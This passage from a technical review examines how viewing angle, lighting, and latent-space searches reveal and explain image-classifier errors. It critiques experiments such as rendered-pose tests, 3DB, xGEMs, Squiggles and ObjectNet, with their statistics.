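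Alcorn and colleagues then drew poses at random from the whole range of rotations and positions. For the median object, the network labelled only 3.09% of these poses correctly. This figure does not estimate errors on the road, because an object in a random pose is usually tipped over and may be very far away. The researchers themselves consider classifying an arbitrary pose to be an ill-posed problem.

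The one-factor test used 100 correctly classified poses of each object. For each pose, one factor was set to 100 random values while the other five stayed constant. Yaw turns the object about the vertical axis, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tilts it sideways in the picture.

| Factor changed alone | Changes that produced an error | Smallest change that produced an error |
|---|---|---|
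| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's size in the picture |
| Sideways position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |

These are all medians across objects, so for half the objects the typical smallest change was even less. The random search also limits precision, because the closest of 100 random values around a full circle is on average nearly two degrees from the starting angle. The search would miss any error nearer than the closest value.

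The starting poses affect the result too. Correctly classified poses made up about 3% of the whole range and clustered in small areas, so a large random change to any factor was likely to move a pose out of its area. Starting from a truck standing upright on a road would probably give lower failure rates.

Yaw equals azimuth only if the object stands upright, and many of the starting poses were tipped. Changing the pitch also changed the shading, because the light shone straight down. Turning an upright truck about the vertical axis left the illumination of every surface unchanged, but tipping it did not. To isolate elevation, one has to move the camera and keep the object and lamp fixed. A plain background, such as the grey one in this experiment, keeps the scenery the same as the camera moves.

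Alcorn and colleagues repeated the random search under bright, medium and dark light. The median difference between an object's best and worst accuracy was 2.29 percentage points. They correctly conclude that the network does badly under all three. But 2.29 points is a large change when the median accuracy is 3.09%, so the poses at which the network succeeds may depend considerably on the light.

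"Strike (with) a Pose" reports that the errors transfer to other networks. AlexNet and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.9% and 99.4% of the images that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence. For AlexNet, at least, this is weak evidence of transfer, because it also misclassified 99.67% of the random poses in another of the paper's experiments. Shared wrong labels are better evidence of a common cause. Out of a thousand possible labels, ResNet-50 chose the same wrong one as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of its errors, and AlexNet did so in 10.1%.

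*Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) introduced a dataset for testing one factor at a time. It uses 92 object models under 27 lighting environments, with separate sets of images for pose, size, camera rotation, occlusion and the change from a top view to a frontal one. Repeating a camera movement under many lights is the right way to address the problem with Alcorn and colleagues' shading, because an error caused by the angle itself should recur under most of those lights.

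### When the angle only reveals the cause

A viewing angle can cause an error without explaining it well. The clearest example comes from *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021), a program for testing image classifiers on rendered scenes. The user supplies 3D models and backgrounds, then chooses which factors to vary and how to search their combinations. The program renders the scenes, records the classifier's answers and summarises the failures.

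Leclerc and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on 3D models of objects from 16 ImageNet classes. Its accuracy varied widely with the orientation of a drill and much less with that of a tennis ball, as one would expect from their shapes. They also traced each visible pixel back to its place on the object's surface, so they could colour each part of the surface by the classifier's accuracy on images showing that part.

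The network classified a coffee mug less accurately when the camera looked down into it and the inside was visible. The researchers suspected this was because the mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee and theirs was empty. They wrote an extension that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, then changed only the liquid while keeping the viewpoint fixed.

The predicted label stayed the same across all mixtures at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. The network was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, while water and milk shifted its predictions towards labels such as "bucket" and "pill bottle". So the steep view matters at least partly because it exposes the contents. An engineer who knew only that the network fails at steep angles might collect more pictures of mugs from above, when pictures of empty mugs would be more useful.

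The experiment has a weak baseline, though. Even in an easy pose on a white background, the network recognised this mug only 13.4% of the time, compared with 42% for ImageNet photographs of mugs. When a network's confidence is already low, any small change to the image may change its answer, so 20.7% could overstate how much the liquid matters for an ordinary mug.

Two changes, made separately, can distinguish the possible explanations:

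| Change the angle, keep the suspected feature as it was | Change the feature, keep the angle | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The error appears | The error remains | The angle itself is responsible |
| No error | The error appears | The feature is responsible, and the angle accompanies or exposes it |
| The error appears | The error disappears | The error needs both |
| No error | No error | The error may need both changes at once, or something else is responsible |

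If most photographs of trucks from above also show them on gravel, a classifier that makes more errors on gravel will seem to fail because of the steep angle. A renderer can help separate the two effects by putting the steep view on asphalt and the level view on gravel.

Sometimes two changes together produce an error that neither produces alone. Leclerc and colleagues found that the network usually recognised an orange at double magnification, but failed at that magnification in front of one particular sunlit mountain scene. Eppel (2024), in *Do large language vision models understand 3D shapes?*, found a similar interaction in models that process both pictures and text. The models could generally match two objects of the same shape if only the orientation or only the material differed, but did poorly relative to people when both differed. Because the task was matching rather than labelling,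 the results show that orientation and material interact but do not give a rate of classification errors.

Testing combinations of factors takes more renders than changing one factor at a time, but far fewer than a complete grid. For eight factors with 180 values each, changing one factor at a time from one starting picture takes 1,433 renders. Testing every pair of factors, with the other six at their starting values, takes about 907,000, which is fewer than the 1.6 million evaluations that Hamdi and Ghanem made. Testing pairs would find the orange's failure if the starting picture were otherwise similar, but it would still miss a failure that needs three simultaneous changes.

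### Angles missing from the training pictures

When an angle passes the one-factor test, the usual suspicion is that the network fails there because its training set had few pictures from that side. Hamdi and Ghanem looked for such gaps by averaging the maps of ten cups over the different networks. Averaging should mostly cancel out the peculiarities of any single network or cup and leave the effects of gaps in the shared training data. Some regions of low scores remained, and the researchers suggest that ImageNet may lack cups from those angles.

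Averaging over networks and cups can't by itself show that the errors come from views missing in the training data. The networks had the same training data, but they were also tested on images from the same renderer, and the cups had the same basic shape. A cup seen from directly above is a circle, which would be hard to recognise even with plenty of examples. Counting ImageNet's cups by viewing angle would test the explanation, as would retraining a network with the missing views added.

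Alcorn and colleagues tried the second remedy by adding misclassified poses of the 30 objects to AlexNet's training pictures. The network's error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had learned what these particular objects look like from odd angles, which helped little with a different bus. An engineer who adds steep views of one pickup to the training pictures should therefore test the retrained network on another pickup.

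In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) studied when networks can recognize objects from directions not shown for those objects in training. They rendered 15,000 street scenes with five car models and divided a quarter turn of azimuth into five bins of 18 degrees, giving 25 combinations of model and direction. They set aside five combinations for testing, one for each car and each direction. The network therefore saw every car and every direction in training, but not, for example, a Ford Thunderbird from the side.

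They then varied how many of the other 20 combinations appeared in training while keeping the total number of pictures the same. Networks trained on more combinations did substantially better on the unseen ones, even though they had fewer pictures of each training combination. They did somewhat worse on combinations they had seen. The researchers also checked that the improvement was not just due to the training views being closer to the test views.

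The result held for five types of convolutional network and on photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable. It also implies that a gap in azimuth for one car need not lead to errors if the network has seen enough other cars from that side. Missing angles therefore suggest where to look for errors, but an error map is still needed to check whether the network makes errors there.

The main accuracy measure is the geometric mean of the accuracies on two tasks, naming the car and naming the direction. The two accuracies did not always rise together, so the improvement doesn't reflect labelling alone. Networks with separate layers for the two tasks did much better on unseen combinations of car and direction than networks that shared layers, and they also did better on each task individually.

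Madan and colleagues attribute this to specialised units, which respond to one car from any direction or to one direction for any car. They score a unit for a car by

Γ = √(S · I)

S is (A − B)/(A + B), where A is the unit's average activity for its preferred car and B is its average activity for the other cars. I is 1 minus the difference between the unit's highest and lowest activity for its preferred car across directions. If a unit's activity for its preferred car, the Thunderbird, averages 0.8 and ranges from 0.7 to 0.9 across directions, and its activity for the other cars averages 0.2, then S = 0.6, I = 0.8 and Γ = 0.69. Scores rose along with accuracy on unseen combinations, but this is a correlation. Changing the units directly would better test whether they cause the improvement.

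### Errors with no pattern in camera position

If gaps in the training data were the only cause of errors at certain angles, filling every gap would remove those errors. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) came close to testing this in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*. They rendered about half a million pictures of 3D models from 11 categories and drew the camera and light settings uniformly at random, so no direction was rare. They also gave every object the same plain material and kept the background constant.

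The networks still made many mistakes on new pictures from the same distribution. A ResNet18 was right 75% of the time on objects it had trained on, and a vision transformer 58% of the time. The researchers plotted the camera positions of the misclassified pictures and found no clear pattern. The errors were spread over all directions, including those from which people recognise objects easily.

This is the strongest evidence in this group of experiments against explaining errors by angle in general. A statement such as "it fails above 35 degrees" works only if errors cluster in one region. Hamdi and Ghanem found such regions in networks trained on photographs, and Mahler and colleagues found them in networks trained on a limited range of elevations. With uniform training, these regions may largely disappear. The few scattered errors inside the SUV network's trained range are consistent with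 this.

Madan and colleagues' plots of camera positions could hide a pattern in the errors, because each scene has ten numbers for the camera and eleven for each of up to four lights, and the plots leave out most of them. Suppose a network always misclassifies a chair when the camera faces the lamp. For any fixed lamp, the errors occupy a compact region, but this region moves with the lamp, so plotting many lamps together spreads the errors over all directions. A separate map for one object under one light would show whether the errors cluster.

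They also searched for errors close to correctly classified views. Their method, CMA-Search, is an evolutionary search. It tries camera settings near the starting one, and uses the more damaging ones to choose the next batch. It needs no gradients and stays within the range of settings used in training. The table gives the share of correct pictures near which it found an error, with the average size of the change as a percentage of the setting's range:

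| Network | Camera: errors found | Camera: average change | Light: errors found | Light: average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| Anti-aliased network | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |
| Distilled DeiT, another transformer | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |

The camera could be up to eight units from the centre on any side. If we take the range of each coordinate as 16 units, a change of 1.83% is about 0.3 units. At a distance of five units, that moves the camera by at most about three degrees. Errors this close to correct views suggest small pockets or finely folded boundaries. An angle can still locate one such error, but it won't give a short rule that covers many.

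The same study suggests that an explanation of errors may apply only to the trained network it was made for. On a simpler task, with lists of 20 numbers instead of pictures, Madan and colleagues found a network for which their search rarely turned up errors near correctly classified points. In networks trained on a fresh sample of data, the search also found an error near only 8% of correct points, but in networks with new random starting weights, the share was 99%. If image classifiers behave similarly, an engineer has to redraw the error map after every retraining from scratch, even if the data and network design stay the same.

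### Newer models

In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) come closest to repeating these experiments on more recent models. They tested nine general-purpose networks, which convert a picture into a list of features, on pictures of 8,200 household objects rendered every five degrees around a full turn. For each view, they measured how much the features differed from those of neighbouring views, and they called the view unstable if this difference was among the largest 3%.

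The unstable views fall into two groups. In accidental views, the camera position hides the object's shape, as when a painting is seen exactly edge-on. The others are unusual views, which are probably rare in the training data. CLIP, a model that compares images with written labels, correctly labeled 40.23% of the stable views, 22.47% of the unusual ones and 0.84% of the accidental ones.

The drop is large, but the pictures also varied in elevation and lighting, so this isn't a test of azimuth alone. An error map also needs a human baseline because of accidental views. No classifier could be expected to name a painting from its edge, so a failure there reflects the view more than the network.

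Comparing the nine networks helps with the earlier question about gaps in ImageNet. Pairs of networks agreed moderately on which views were accidental, with an average overlap of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the overlap for unusual views was only 0.12. This fits the idea that geometry makes some views difficult for every network, while the difficulty of the rest depends on training. However, the researchers separated the two groups by automatic clustering, which matched human judgement of accidental views only 78% of the time.

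Studies from 2025 and 2026 test newer models, but on tasks other than classification. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tests whether models can match parts of an object across views. Performance typically fell as the views moved further apart. DINOv3 was generally the best model but was among the worst for coat racks and guitar stands at the most extreme angles. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026), models picked the odd one out among pictures of objects. DINOv2-Large scored 28.5% on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, while models trained on several views of the same scene reached human accuracy.

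*PoseBench* (2026) has the most suitable design, with 125 objects, 31 networks, and background, lighting and occlusion kept essentially fixed. But it measures how well a network's features reflect the pose, which doesn't show whether the label it gives the object changes with the viewpoint. A network can represent the pose accurately and still label the object correctly from every side, as the specialised units in the car experiment illustrate. *Ultimate3D* (2026) asks models to name the camera's viewpoint in words, which doesn't show whether the object's label changes either. Its categories also depend on differences people can't see, since a view at 16 degrees of elevation counts as "top" and one at 14 degrees as "horizontal".

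None of these four studies varies azimuth or elevation alone and records whether a classifier's label changes. Their results make it plausible that viewpoint still matters for current models, but they can't replace the error rates from 2018 to 2021.

### What a learned manifold adds when a simulator exists

For azimuth and elevation themselves, it adds little. A renderer gives the slope of the classifier's score in azimuth from two pictures:

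∂f/∂a ≈ [ f(a + h/2, e) − f(a − h/2, e) ] / h

Two more pictures give the slope in elevation. A search that uses these slopes and renders the object at the new angles doesn't need an estimated tangent plane or the Nyström projection.

Alcorn and colleagues used the two-picture formula to search for poses that Inception-v3 would misclassify as a chosen label. The method succeeded in 92% of attempts, against 78% for random search. A differentiable renderer, which computes the slopes directly, succeeded in 32%, but its pictures were of lower quality and the comparison isn't exact.

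Learning the manifold also might not reveal a cause that the simulator's user had overlooked. The reflection on the SUV, for example, had no coordinate of its own because the lighting never varied.

Recovered coordinates are useful mainly for images that were not rendered. Neural reconstructions of real objects from photographs can replace purchased 3D models, but they need enough views of the same object. A company with a million photographs of different pickups could instead use an accurate recovered coordinate to sort them by elevation and see where errors become frequent.

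Results from rendered images also have to hold for real photographs. Leclerc and colleagues checked this by recreating rendered scenes in a real room. For each object, they chose five renders that the network had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified, then photographed the object in the same positions. In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both. Because half of the chosen renders were failures, chance agreement would have been 50%, so the result is good but not close to perfect. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as the hammer and drill, which is a concern for vehicles with shiny paint and glass.

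A simulator is still the best place to test whether recovered coordinates can be trusted. One could give the manifold method the rendered images and only a few of their angles, let it recover the rest, and map the classifier's errors using the recovered angles. Comparing this map with one drawn from the true angles would show how many regions of error are misplaced.

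## Experiments in the latent spaces of generative models

A renderer needs a 3D model of the object, which most photograph collections don't include. A generative model, a network trained to produce new pictures that resemble its training pictures, can replace the renderer. It turns a list of numbers, the latent code z, into a picture x = g(z). If training has gone well, the pictures it can produce approximate the class manifold, and the code serves as the intrinsic parameters. But nobody chose what the numbers in the code mean, and Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows that the pictures alone cannot determine what they mean.

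The main experiments in this section date from 2018 to 2024 and mostly use small pictures of digits, letters and faces. None involves moving a camera around a solid object, but they show whether people can find and describe errors by moving along a learned manifold. Explaining errors by viewing angle requires the same ability.

### From a code to a changed label

An encoder first converts a picture into its code. The search then changes the code in small steps, decoding each new code into a picture and classifying that picture, until the label changes. A person compares the first and last pictures and describes the difference.

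The gradient of the loss determines each step. Let J be the matrix of derivatives ∂g/∂z, with one column for each number in the code. A step of size α along the loss gradient in the code changes the picture, to first order, by

α J Jᵀ ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the pixels. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes the part of the gradient that no small change of code can produce, and multiplying by J turns the rest back into pixels. If the columns of J are perpendicular and of length 1, this is the same as the tangent step in the vehicle search.

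The scale of the latent code can affect the search. If one unit of a latent coordinate stands for 10 degrees of elevation instead of 1 degree, the matching column of the generator's Jacobian J is ten times as long, and a gradient step along that coordinate changes the picture a hundred times as much. A latent search can therefore favour elevation over azimuth simply because the generator stores elevation on a coarser scale.

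### Letters with known factors

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, began with images whose manifold they knew. Their FONTS dataset contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, with each letter randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated in a 28-by-28-pixel image. Six numbers describe the transformation, and rotation ranges from −90 to 90 degrees. Rotating a letter within the image corresponds to camera roll, not azimuth, but the true coordinates are recorded, as they are with a renderer.

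They attacked small convolutional networks in two ways, changing either each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 or each coordinate of the latent code by up to 0.3. To check whether a pixel attack had left the manifold, they looked for the valid transformation whose picture was closest to the attacked one. The closest picture was almost always the original, so the attack had moved nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

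The latent attack also found errors, though with much more difficulty. These errors have the advantage that people can understand them, because the picture shows the same letter turned or sheared a little further.

A limit of 0.3 allows very different amounts of change in different coordinates. If the codes use the published units, it allows 17 degrees of rotation, about a tenth of the range, but three quarters of the range of shifts. The kind of error the search finds then depends partly on the units.

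Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 pictures. As the number grew, both the test error and the success rate of the latent attack fell. They conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalisation, the ability to classify new pictures from the same source.

The success rate of a latent attack is closely related to the test error, but it also depends on how scattered the errors are. Suppose the error map covers 360 degrees of azimuth and 45 degrees of elevation, and the classifier fails only in one square of 10 by 10 degrees in the middle, which is 0.6% of the views. A search that can move up to 15 degrees either way in each angle reaches this square from about 9% of the correctly classified views. If the same 100 square degrees were spread evenly over the map as 100 separate squares, the test error would still be 0.6%, but the search could reach an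 error from every view.

The researchers also trained networks on the errors from the latent search, which the vehicle study had not done. This lowered the test error considerably on FONTS, especially with few training pictures. They had no true factors for handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, so they trained a separate generator for each class. The benefit was smaller for digits and largely disappeared for clothes, whose manifold is harder to learn.

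Searching over the six known transformations instead restored the benefit on both data sets and worked better than transforming the pictures at random. For vehicle pictures with recorded angles, searching over the angles may therefore help training more than searching on a learned manifold.

### Faces that change more than their hair

Some latent searches are meant to change what the picture shows in order to find a counterfactual, a realistic picture close to the original that the classifier assigns to a different, chosen class. If the search turns a dark-haired person blond and the classifier labels the picture "blond", the classifier is right, and the useful information is in whatever else changed.

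Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, used this to find out whether a hair-colour classifier relies on gender. Their search minimises the distance between the original and generated pictures plus a weighted loss for the target label. They trained two networks to tell black hair from blond in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. One network trained on all the black-haired and blond faces, the other only on black-haired men and blond women. The researchers moved each face along the learned manifold until the hair label changed, and a third network judged whether the apparent gender had changed too:

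| Starting face | Gender changed, trained on all faces | Gender changed, trained on the skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| All faces | 17% | 43% |
| Black-haired men | 46% | 77% |
| Black-haired women | 2% | 0.5% |
| Blond men | 14% | 15% |
| Blond women | 5% | 50% |

The skewed training mattered, since the two networks gave different results. But it doesn't explain the 46% for black-haired men under the first network, which may be due to the generator. The published rates imply that men made up only about 6% of the blond faces but half of the black-haired ones. A generator trained on similar pictures has had few examples of blond men, so a path from a black-haired man to blond hair will often end at a woman, whatever the classifier relies on.

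The comparison between two classifiers is still informative because both used the same generator, but a single rate is hard to interpret. Vehicles would pose the same problem if most steep views in a collection showed white trucks. A latent path towards a steeper view would then also whiten the truck, and either change could explain a classifier's error.

### What an encoder loses

Encoding and decoding an image can alter it before any search begins. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) compares three types of generator on this point.

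An autoencoder loses information unless training is perfect and the code has exactly as many dimensions as the data manifold. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains its generator against a second network that tries to tell generated pictures from real ones. A GAN normally has no encoder, so finding a code that reproduces a given photograph requires a search, and such a code may not exist. In one of the researchers' examples, the reconstruction failed to reproduce a person's arm.

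A normalizing flow avoids this loss because the network is invertible, so every picture has exactly one code. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that steps in the latent space of a well-trained flow stay close to the data manifold if the data form a thin enough layer around it. In the notation above, the matrix JJᵀ shrinks the part of the gradient that points away from the layer. The directions it shrinks least approximate the tangent space, so we can also get tangent directions from a flow without searching for neighbouring pictures.

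They tested this on points along a helix in three dimensions, with the upper half in one class and the lower half in the other. Across 1,000 successful searches, the median distance from the helix was 2.34 when they followed the gradient in ordinary space and 0.01 when they followed it in the flow's latent space. For chest X-rays, the search from "healthy" to "enlarged heart" mostly brightened the centre of the image, which made the heart look larger.

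Searching a flow's latent space keeps all the information in the picture, but the code has as many numbers as the picture. For a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels that is 12,288, and no single one of them needs to correspond to azimuth or elevation.

The vehicle search works directly with pixel values and has no trained encoder. It avoids some of the distortions of an autoencoder, because the Nyström projection can only blend training pictures and so can't introduce new details the way a trained generator can. But it reduces every picture to M eigenfunction values, and in this respect it is an autoencoder with a linear decoder.

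We can estimate the blur for the idealised band of 360 by 45 degrees. With M = 200, the fastest eigenfunctions complete half a wave in about 8 degrees. The ends of a vehicle 100 pixels long move by up to 7 pixels over that angle, so the projection blurs the outline by roughly that much. Keeping details that change within a single degree would take about 13,000 eigenfunctions for 16,200 pictures, and the projection would then also reproduce most of the noise. Working near pixel space therefore avoids the errors of a trained encoder but introduces blur.

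A simple control for both methods is to classify a picture after encoding and decoding it with its code unchanged, or after projecting it without an attack. If the label has already changed, the error comes from the reconstruction and shouldn't count as a failure at some viewing angle. None of these studies compares an autoencoder, a flow and the Nyström projection on the same pictures, so they don't show which fails this control most often.

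### When a latent move changes the true class

An H turned by 90 degrees looks like an I with serifs. Both letters are in FONTS, and the permitted rotations include 90 degrees. If a search rotates an H that far and the classifier labels it "I", the recorded label is still H, but few people would call the classification a mistake.

Stutz and colleagues count a picture as an on-manifold adversarial example only if the classifier mislabels it and the original label is still the most probable one given the picture. Nobody knows these probabilities for photographs, so the researchers trained one generator per class and assumed that everything it produces belongs to that class. Kindermans and Staats (2022) object in *When adversarial examples are excusable* that classes can overlap, since a handwritten 1 may be indistinguishable from a 7.

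Li, Jiang and Ma (2024), in *Transcending Adversarial Perturbations*, make a similar assumption. Their generator receives a class code along with codes for other visible features, and they take the class code as the true label. The errors they found on handwritten digits transferred to other networks at an average rate of 87%. This high rate could mean that the networks share a weakness, or that some of the pictures really changed class, since every good classifier would then give the same "wrong" answer. People could distinguish these cases by labelling the generated pictures without seeing the class code or the networks' predictions.

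Kindermans and Staats avoided the problem with a data set called Squiggles. A program draws a curve from a latent code, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. After every latent attack, the program computes the correct answer again from 100 points on the curve. The researchers trained a ResNet-34, a standard image network, on 66 million of these pictures and tested it in several ways:

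| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 98.75% |
| Latent attack of the most damaging size | 94.8% |
| Pixel attack that is very hard to see | 12.86% |
| Same pixel attack after training with random pixel noise | 92.84% |

The contrast between the second and third rows is strong evidence that most of this network's adversarial errors lie off the manifold. The last row also supports this, because adding noise to the training pictures thickens the manifold until it includes the attacked pictures.

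The errors that remained on the manifold tended to be hard cases. Kindermans and Staats measured a picture's difficulty by how little its latent code had to change before the correct answer changed. Of the pictures the network misclassified without any attack, 53% were within the smallest distance they tested from the boundary where the correct answer changes, compared with 6% of all pictures. A curve this close to the boundary may nearly touch itself, and people also find it hard to judge. Errors from the latent attack were further from the boundary than these, but closer than typical pictures.

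Larger latent moves did not cause more errors. They changed the true answer more often, and they sometimes made the curve easier to classify. The attack follows the network's loss, and the program recomputes the true answer only afterwards, so many large moves end at a curve that has changed class and that the network labels correctly. A search that avoided such changes might find more errors, so accuracy under the worst latent move could be lower than 94.8%.

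The result also depends on a large training set. The same network reached only 89.35% accuracy when trained on about 33,000 images, and the published latent attacks were tested on the networks trained on 66 million. By contrast, the less accurate networks of Madan, Pfister and colleagues often failed after a small change to the camera.

These findings are compatible. Pixel attacks nearly always produce images off the manifold, as Stutz and colleagues also found. Errors on the manifold are common in a mediocre classifier and become rare as it approaches perfect accuracy. Viewing angle can describe only errors on the manifold, so it is most useful for explaining the errors of classifiers that still make many ordinary mistakes. It can't account for the pixel attacks that fool even very accurate classifiers.

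Viewing angle has an advantage over most latent coordinates because seeing a pickup from another side doesn't change its class. However, a learned code may mix angle with body shape, so a path that begins with a covered pickup could end at an SUV. Before anyone calls the classifier's answer an error, people should label the final picture without seeing that answer.

### Names given afterwards

Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, looked for directions that describe failures across a whole class instead of in a single picture. They used StyleGAN2, a GAN whose intermediate coordinates tend to control separate visible features. They trained it on handwritten digits, half blurred and noisy, and tested a small network that was 97% accurate on such pictures.

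For each coordinate, they averaged the gradient of the correct digit's score over many generated pictures, and ranked the coordinates by this average. They then took an average digit and moved it along one high-ranking coordinate at a time until the score fell to 0.5. In one example, the pictures showed that three of the top ten coordinates added noise, three deformed the digit, three hid part of it and one made it fainter.

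The names given to the directions are easy to understand but have no units, and another viewer might choose different ones. Some directions also changed the digit. Moving the average 3 along them produced pictures resembling an 8, a 1 or a 5, so the falling score was at least partly correct. The researchers tested only generated pictures, and they note that using real ones would require finding their latent codes first. In a later study, *Explaining an image classifier with a generative model conditioned by uncertainty*, Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2024) made the classifier's uncertainty an input to the generative model.

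Ranking by average gradient would work badly for viewing angle. Over a full turn of azimuth, the score returns to its starting value, so its rises and falls cancel. The average gradient over evenly spread views is then zero, even if the classifier fails on every picture from behind. For elevation, the average depends only on the scores at the lowest and highest views, so a failure between 20 and 30 degrees does not change it. Averaging the gradient's absolute value would avoid this cancellation.

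### Captions for failures

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) chose the words by computer in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*. They used CLIP, which places pictures and captions in the same space, so that a photograph of a cat lies near the caption "a photo of a cat". For each class, they took photographs that the classifier under test had not trained on and fitted a flat boundary in CLIP's space between those it labelled correctly and those it mislabelled. The failure direction is perpendicular to this boundary.

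To describe it, they started from a general caption r and a list of more specific captions c. They computed

(c − r) / ‖c − r‖

for each specific caption, which isolates what its extra words add, and chose the caption for which this vector best matched the failure direction.

The first experiments tested the method on deliberately created failures. In each of 20 broad categories of pictures, most training examples of one subcategory were removed, such as beavers among the aquatic mammals. The method ranked the caption for that subcategory first in 80% of the categories and first or second in 95%. On a standard set of small photographs with no planted failures, the method identified white cats on grass as difficult, and the classifier was less accurate on photographs matching that kind of caption.

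One of their examples involves a real viewing direction. In most of their chest X-rays, the beam entered from the back, but in 38% of those labelled as free of fluid around the lungs, it entered from the front, half a turn of azimuth away. Front-entry X-rays made up 55% of the classifier's errors in this group and 60% of the X-rays that the failure direction marked as difficult. From these figures, the error rate was about 18% for front-entry X-rays and 9% for the others.

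The direction of the beam may not cause the failures, though. Back-entry X-rays are usually clearer, and the patient has to be well enough to stand for them. A classifier that fails on front-entry X-rays could be reacting to blur, or to signs of illness other than the fluid. The researchers could link the failures to the beam's direction because the data set recorded it, but the X-rays themselves mainly looked blurrier and darker.

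The three kinds of description have different strengths:

| Description | Example | What it can express | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent direction named by a viewer | "deforms the digit" | Any change the generator can draw, even one without a common name | The direction may change several things, and the name covers one |
| Caption matched to a failure direction | "a photo of a white cat on grass" | Objects, colours and settings, in ordinary words | The best caption on the list wins even if none fits well |
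| Measured angle | "above 35 degrees of elevation" | A threshold that anyone with a camera can test | The angle may only accompany the cause, and its decimals may suggest too much precision |

Adding captions such as "seen from above" to the list would not distinguish an elevation of 30 degrees from one of 40. If CLIP's space represents elevation as a straight line, a flat boundary can separate steep views from level ones, but it can't separate failures between 20 and 30 degrees from the correctly classified views on both sides. Michalkiewicz and colleagues found that CLIP itself has difficulty with unusual views, so it may place two views close together even though the classifier under test treats them differently.

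Jain and colleagues also used a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, to make new training pictures from their captions. They generated 100 pictures per class from the captions for difficult cases and retrained the network's last layer with them. Accuracy on real photographs matching those captions improved more than it did with pictures generated from general captions. This is good evidence that the captions described something relevant to the errors. The same test would work for angles if the generator could reliably produce a requested elevation.

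One can also use diffusion models to search for errors directly. Each denoising step then includes a small change that raises the classifier's loss, which steers the image toward one the classifier gets wrong. The result can look much more natural than the faces and digits of the earlier experiments, but its true class is still uncertain, because a change large enough to alter the classifier's answer may also alter the object. And if one requests an elevation of 40 degrees, one still has to measure the elevation in the finished image.

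## Evidence from photographs and from recent models

Photographs can test a classifier under the conditions in which people use it, but they rarely come with camera angles, and most show the front of an object from eye level. If 2% of a test set shows trucks from steeply above, a classifier that fails on all of them loses only two percentage points of accuracy, and researchers may not notice. To address these problems, researchers have tried giving photographers instructions, photographing one object from many sides, reconstructing the object in 3D, and estimating the camera angle from a finished photograph.

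### Photographs taken to instructions

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, asked workers to photograph objects in their own homes. For each picture, they told the worker which kind of object to use and assigned a random rotation, background and viewpoint. This produced 50,000 test pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet.

On the shared classes, networks from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018) performed 40–45% worse than on ImageNet. These classes are only slightly harder than ImageNet's average, so the choice of classes explains little of the drop. Newer networks did better on both collections, but the gap stayed large.

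The drop combines the effects of rotation, background and viewpoint, so it doesn't measure the effect of viewpoint alone. But the instructions assigned viewpoints at random, independently of background and rotation, so comparing accuracy between viewpoints estimates the average effect of viewpoint, much as a randomised trial estimates the effect of a drug. However, this comparison uses the requested angle rather than a measured one, and two workers who both photograph a chair "from above" may hold their cameras 30 degrees apart.

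ObjectNet is also too small for an error map of a single class. It has about 160 pictures per class, so dividing them into twelve sectors of azimuth and three bands of elevation leaves four or five pictures in each of the 36 cells.

### The same object from many sides

Structure from motion estimates camera positions from several photographs of the same object by matching points between the pictures and solving for the positions that fit the matches. MVImgNet, a collection of 6.5 million video frames of real objects in 238 categories, includes camera positions computed this way. They give the rotation between any two frames, but not which side of the object is the front, so someone still has to set the zero of azimuth.

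*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, the December 2025 test of vision encoders, uses 15 categories from MVImgNet. It measures each frame's angle from the first frame of the same object as

θ = arccos( (trace(R) − 1) / 2 )

where R is the rotation between the two cameras. This single number mixes azimuth, elevation and roll. A camera that circles 30 degrees around a sofa and a camera that rises 30 degrees above it both get θ = 30.

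The researchers sorted the frames into seven bins, centred on 0, 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 degrees, and kept the frame closest to each centre. The chosen frames differ from the centres by a standard deviation of 1 to 2 degrees, depending on the category. This does not include any error in the reconstructed camera positions.

In the test, an encoder turns small patches of the stored pictures into features, and each patch keeps its correct label. The program then labels every patch of a new view by finding the 30 stored patches with the most similar features. The score is the area where the predicted and true outlines overlap, divided by the area that they cover together, averaged over the 15 categories and the background:

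| Encoder | Stored views at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° | Stored view at 0° only |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 |
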